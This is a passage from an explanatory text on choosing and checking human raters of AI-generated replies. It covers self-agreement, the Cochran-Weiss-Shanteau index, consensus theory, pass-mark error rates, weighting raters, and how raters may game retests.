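Staggered intervals are hard to use because they require many repeats. At a self-agreement of about 70%, even 500 repeats per interval leave a standard error of two percentage points, as large as the monthly decline in the example. Only a project that pools many raters could collect that many, and the pooled data would show how fast raters drift on average but not whether a particular rater has drifted.

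## Using self-agreement to select raters

An organiser could give several raters the same retest and keep the ones who match themselves most often, but a rater who gave every reply a 3 would come top. Weiss and Shanteau proposed a better measure in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), partly to help with selecting and training experts. They argue that an expert has to treat similar cases similarly, and also has to show **discrimination**, which means giving different verdicts to different items. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) combines the two in a ratio:

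$$CWS = \frac{MS_{between}}{MS_{within}}$$

$MS_{between}$ is the mean square between items, which is large when the rater's average scores vary widely from item to item. $MS_{within}$ is the mean square between repeats of the same item, which is large when the rater's scores for the same item vary widely.

Suppose two raters each score three replies twice, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Scores repeated exactly | CWS |
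|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 0 of 3 | 36 |
| Rater B | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

Rater A's averages for the three replies are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. Each score lies half a point from its reply's average. The mean squares are therefore

$$MS_{between} = \frac{2(3^2 + 0^2 + 3^2)}{2} = 18 \qquad MS_{within} = \frac{6 \times 0.5^2}{3} = 0.5$$

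and CWS is 36. For rater B, both mean squares are 0.17, so CWS is 1. Rater B repeats more scores exactly but hardly distinguishes the replies, while rater A never repeats a score but always puts the replies in the same order.

With two scores per item, the index contains the same information as a simple form of the intraclass correlation:

$$ICC = \frac{CWS - 1}{CWS + 1}$$

The invented rater who scored ten pieces of advice twice, a month apart, has a CWS of 7.8, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.77. An organiser who already calculates this ICC would get the same ranking of raters from CWS. Both figures fall when the items are alike, so an organiser can compare raters only if they scored the same items.

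CWS adds no information beyond self-agreement when raters choose between two replies in shuffled order. Each rater then picks the left-hand reply about half the time, unless they favor one side, so raters' CWS discrimination scores barely differ. The CWS ratio is roughly $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is self-agreement.

*Refinement* proposes a way to measure, without an answer key, how much information one rater's scores carry. An organiser could use it to find raters who use only a small part of the scale. But a rater who chose scores at random would presumably do well on it, so it can't replace repeated items.

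### How well the index predicts accuracy

In 2009, researchers tested CWS on two tasks with known answers. Twenty college students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads, after seeing each pair for three to five seconds. They did every problem twice. When the researchers ranked the students by CWS and by average error, the rankings had a correlation of 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose CWS was far higher than anyone else's.

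Twelve experienced golfers then putted at a target from nine starting points, between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated CWS from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's position. The correlation between CWS and accuracy was 0.68.

Both samples are small, and the 95% intervals run from roughly 0 to 0.75 for the students and 0.2 to 0.9 for the golfers. If the estimates are about right and an organiser kept the half of the students with the higher CWS, two-thirds of those kept would belong to the more accurate half. The same selection would give three-quarters for the golfers, while choosing at random would give half for either group.

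Comparing golfers with each other worked better. The researchers also ranked them by how far their putts strayed from the group's average for each target, and that ranking correlated with accuracy at 0.89.

However, these tasks leave out the error that matters most in ratings of advice, which is interpreting the criterion differently from the organiser. The golfers were all aiming at the same target and could see it. If a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative", rating consistently doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

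Weiss and Shanteau describe a high CWS as necessary but not sufficient for good judgement, and they acknowledge that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can still score high. For example, a rater who scores replies purely by length gives different replies different scores but never changes a score on a repeat, so $MS_{within}$ is 0 and CWS is infinite. A high CWS is necessary only when the items really differ in quality, since an excellent rater given ten equally good replies would have a low CWS.

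### Checks that stable mistakes can fail

An organiser therefore needs checks that a consistent but mistaken rater would fail. The usual checks each detect a different kind of mistake.

| Check | Stable mistake it can expose | Stable mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same reply on both sides | A habit of picking one side | A preference for length |
| The same reply, with one copy padded | A preference for length | A misreading of the criteria |
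| The same request in different words | A reaction to particular words | A misreading of the criteria |
| Circular preferences | A standard that switches from pair to pair | Any single rule, good or bad |
| Agreement with other raters | One person's prejudice or misreading | A mistake that most raters share |
| Known-answer items | Ignorance of the subject | A mistake that arises only where no key exists |

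Pairs of identical replies are easy to prepare as a check on raters. If the form allows ties, a careful rater should always mark one. If it doesn't, a single pair shows nothing, but a rater who picks the left-hand copy in 18 out of 20 pairs almost certainly favors the left side. Padding one copy with sentences that add nothing makes the check much more useful, because a rater who keeps preferring the padded copy is rewarding length.

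**Equivalent wordings** catch raters who respond to a prompt's wording rather than its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of requests for steps to "hack a computer" and to "gain unauthorized access to a computer system". A rater who always scores the blunt version 90 for harm and the formal version 40 would have perfect self-agreement on exact repeats. The researchers suggest preparing such pairs for 10 to 15% of items and estimate that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work. That allows about ten seconds a pair, which seems far too little because a small change in wording can easily change the request.

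A rater can have circular preferences and still give exactly the same answers on a retest. For example, a rater might pick the more accurate of two replies, but pick the warmer one if the two are within a point of each other for accuracy.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 5 |

The rater prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because those pairs are close in accuracy, but prefers X to Z. The rater would make the same three choices on every retest, even though they can't form a ranking. Amidei calculates that when ties are allowed, a rater choosing at random avoids such contradictions in 13 of the 27 possible outcomes, or 48%, and proposes correcting for this chance rate as kappa does. A rater who avoided them in 80% of triplets would then score about 0.6. Raters who judge purely by length never contradict themselves like this, so the check would not exclude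 them.

**Consensus theory** estimates each rater's competence from how often the raters agree with each other. Suppose every item has one right verdict out of two, and raters make their mistakes independently. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ is right, and let $d_i = 2p_i - 1$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and their agreement $a_{ij}$ then satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = d_i d_j$$

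Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three competences. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

$$d_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. The organiser doesn't need to know any of the correct answers, but does have to assume that raters are right more often than not, because the figures fit equally well if the three are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

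In *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, Weller and Mann (1997) tested a model of this kind on 1,200 simulated datasets and on a set of elbow X-rays whose diagnoses could be checked against follow-up data. When raters were highly competent, the model accurately estimated their competence and the diagnoses, even if they were biased towards one answer.

That is encouraging for X-rays, but the assumption of independent mistakes is harder to accept for advice. If three raters always choose the longer reply, they always agree, and the calculation estimates that each is right 100% of the time. It would also give a low competence score to a fourth rater who judged the content. Where a question has several defensible answers or asks about taste, disagreeing with the majority isn't a mistake.

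Selecting raters by agreement also makes later agreement figures less informative. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five human answers for each task in a dataset about how long events last. It used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) scores to filter out unreliable workers and weight the answers of the rest, and it describes the filtering as a way to achieve substantial agreement. High agreement among the remaining workers is then partly a result of the filter, and an organiser would need to test them on new items to find out how much they really agree.

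**Known-answer items** can test whether a rater knows the subject. Raters of medical advice, for example, might be asked about doses and drug interactions. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, let trained raters start live work only if their practice verdicts agreed closely enough with expert labels. This related check can catch a rater who misunderstands the criteria, as long as the experts understand them as the organiser intends.

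Organisers can choose known-answer items that expose a suspected habit. If the shorter reply is better in half the pairs, a rater who judges by length alone will get only half of them right. But passing shows only that the rater can put quality before length when the difference in quality is clear enough for someone to have written an answer key.

### Pass marks and the errors they make

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to estimate individual consistency. Suppose an organiser uses 20 repeats and sets a pass mark of 80%, so a rater needs 16 matches. The table shows how often two kinds of rater would get the wrong result with 20 repeats and with 100.

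| True self-agreement | Wrong result | 20 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Passes | 24% | 2% |
| 85% | Fails | 17% | 7% |

If 50 applicants of each kind took the 20-repeat test, about 53 would pass, and 12 of those would have a true self-agreement of 70%. Letting failed applicants retake the test with new items would make this worse, because someone with a true self-agreement of 70% has a 42% chance of passing at least one of two attempts.

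An organiser could pass raters with at least 18 matches out of 20 repeats, reject those with 12 or fewer, and give everyone else more repeats. Only 4% of the weaker raters would pass in the first round, and fewer than 1% of the stronger ones would fail. But about three-quarters of the weaker raters and three-fifths of the stronger ones would need another round.

More repeats are affordable in a long project. In a cost estimate by Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per rater and adds \$250 to a budget of \$5,000. Getting 100 repeats is harder in a trial before hiring, especially if the organiser wants two weeks between showings of the same item.

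The pass mark also has to suit the task. An equally consistent rater can have a self-agreement of 45% when assigning one of five grades and 91% when flagging the worst tenth of replies, so a pass mark of 80% would be much too strict for the first task and easy to meet on the second. Near ties also lower self-agreement. A perfect rater who has to guess on 30 out of 100 pairs because they are nearly tied will repeat only about 85% of verdicts, and would usually fail a mark of 90%.

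For scores, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how much attentive raters vary on items with an obvious answer, then setting the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. This has the advantage of using real raters on the real scale. But attentive people vary less on obvious items than on difficult ones, so a limit based on obvious items will be too strict for ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues also mention the alternative of asking what size of change would alter the decision. For example, if a reply needs a score of 4 to be sent, a change from 4 to 3 matters but a change from 2 to 1 doesn't.

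### How much raters really differ

Selecting raters by self-agreement is worthwhile only if some of them are much more consistent than others. In the four-task study by Abercrombie and colleagues, the standard deviation between the 16 raters was 4.3 percentage points. With 200 repeats each, sampling error alone would produce about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.742 \times 0.258}{200}} = 3.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

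Independent variances add up, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves the variance of the raters' true rates:

$$4.3^2 - 3.1^2 = 18.5 - 9.6 = 8.9$$

That corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so roughly half the variance between raters was sampling error. With only 16 raters, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from less than one point to about six.

If half the variance is sampling error, the best guess for any rater's true self-agreement is halfway between their own figure and the group's average of 74.2%. That estimate is about 78% for the most consistent rater, instead of 81.5%, and about 71% for the least consistent, instead of 67.5%. Dismissing the lower half of the group would raise the average true self-agreement by less than two points, which is a small gain for losing half the raters.

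The bilingual study of hate speech had a much wider spread in self-agreement, mostly because of one of its 22 raters. That rater gave the same label again only 20% of the time, while the others averaged about 77%. This one result makes the standard deviation at least 12 points, and chance can't plausibly explain a figure that low over 96 comments. Even a test with 20 repeats would almost certainly have identified this rater.

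A retest is therefore better at finding extreme cases than at ranking ordinary raters. But a rater with 20% self-agreement, who reversed most of their verdicts, may have confused the labels "hateful" and "not hateful" in one of the rounds, in which case their judgement was about as steady as everyone else's. Asking them would be better than dropping them from the data.

### What selection does to the results

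Removing inconsistent raters can change the verdicts as well as reduce the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters in half by a measure of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on a 0–100 scale. They say that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and they warn that treating all raters alike gives unstable judgements as much weight as consistent ones.

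Both figures exaggerate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. The average of all the raters lies midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

The paper's appendix also gives a lower count of reversed verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the consistent half reversed 17 verdicts and draws from the inconsistent half reversed 11. Li and colleagues report that the dataset has 150 prompts, so keeping only the consistent raters reversed about 11% of verdicts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts.

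Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so part of the 11% may not be due to consistency. A fair test would compare the consistent half with many random halves.

Another problem is that the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, not by how much they changed on repeated items. A rater who scores nearly every prompt about self-harm close to 100 looks consistent because those scores barely vary. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the researchers measured consistency.

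Still, if consistent people in a group tend to be stricter, selecting them makes the verdicts stricter. Nobody has shown that stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting by their diagnostics would improve a model trained on the ratings.

The researchers also checked whether traits such as age, education, politics and personality predicted inconsistency, and found at most small effects. Filtering raters by self-agreement would probably not have removed any one demographic group from PluriHarms, though it would have removed many of the lenient raters. Inconsistency also varied smoothly across raters, with no gap between good and bad ones, so any cutoff would have been somewhat arbitrary.

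Some projects select judgements instead of raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 972 judgements and removed 151 because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour. After it also dropped ties and weak preferences, 30% of the original judgements remained.

Readers can judge the effect of selection if the organiser reports results with and without the excluded raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) did this in a study where 46 contractors compared outputs. A separate team handled quality control and could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Since there were 933 other reviews, those 14 were unlikely to change the result much.

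### Weighting raters instead of excluding them

If the pass mark is 16 matches out of 20, a rater with 16 is included and one with 15 is excluded. Weighting raters by self-agreement instead gives the two almost equal influence. RobotEQ 3.0, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which ten people chose actions for a robot, weights each person by the share of their choices that stayed the same on repeated scenarios. The 20 repeated scenarios had five possible actions each, so each weight is based on 100 decisions about whether to select an action.

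The weights affect only the average across participants, so a person who often changes their mind counts a little less toward the overall score. Each person's choices remain the standard for predicting that person, which makes sense because the benchmark is about individual tastes.

The adjustment is very mild. Participants selected about 45% of the actions on average, so someone who selected that many at random would repeat their own decision 51% of the time and get a weight of 0.51, about half that of a perfectly consistent participant. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does, would bring a random participant's weight close to 0.

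The weighting barely changed the results. For Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct, a plain average over the ten participants gives a score of 63.9 out of 100 without information about the person and 73.5 with it. The weighted scores are slightly higher, at 64.1 and 73.9, probably because consistent people are easier to predict. Stronger weights would raise the scores further without any improvement in the model, so a benchmark that changes its weights can't compare its new scores with its old ones.

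Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a similar approach for training, which gives less weight to verdicts from inconsistent raters. When estimates of raters' consistency are rough, this is safer than exclusion because a mistake about one rater does less damage. Exclusion is still better for raters who click at random, since their verdicts carry no information. Weighting can't help a project with only one rater, because there are no other verdicts to weight more heavily.

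Neither method deals with stable mistakes, because a rater who always picks the longer reply passes any mark and gets the maximum weight.

### Raters who know about the retest

All these figures assume that retesting doesn't change how raters behave. Tying their pay or job to self-agreement gives them a reason to act differently.

A rater who saves each prompt with their verdict can look up the verdict when the item returns and repeat it every time, without judging the item again. Hiding which items are repeats doesn't stop a rater who searches their notes for every prompt, and neither does swapping the order of the replies if the notes record which reply won.

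A rater can agree with themselves almost perfectly by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply or calling every prompt that mentions a weapon harmful. Following a rule is also faster than reading, so a rater who is paid per item earns more. A careful rater who sometimes reconsiders would have lower self-agreement and earn less. An organiser who rewards the raters with the highest self-agreement may therefore end up with more raters who follow such rules.

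Raters can also become more consistent without meaning to cheat, like the EvalGen participant who graded outputs to match their earlier grades. Rewarding self-agreement would encourage more of this, and the organiser would lose the corrections raters make when they notice a mistake.

Some of this behaviour can be detected. A rater who works from notes may take five seconds over a repeated page that took them three minutes the first time. Their self-agreement may also be much higher on exact repeats than on lightly reworded ones, because a search of their notes would miss the reworded versions. An organiser can look for simple rules by checking how well reply length predicts each rater's choices. Longer replies are sometimes better, so choosing the longer one 60% of the time would be unremarkable, but a rater who does so 98% of the time should have to explain some of those choices.

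Organisers can tell raters that some items will return, without saying which ones or how many. It would also help not to tie pay to self-agreement, and to treat low self-agreement as a reason to talk to the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing flagged raters before excluding them. Raters who gain nothing by matching their old verdicts have little reason to keep notes and more reason to say when they have changed their minds.
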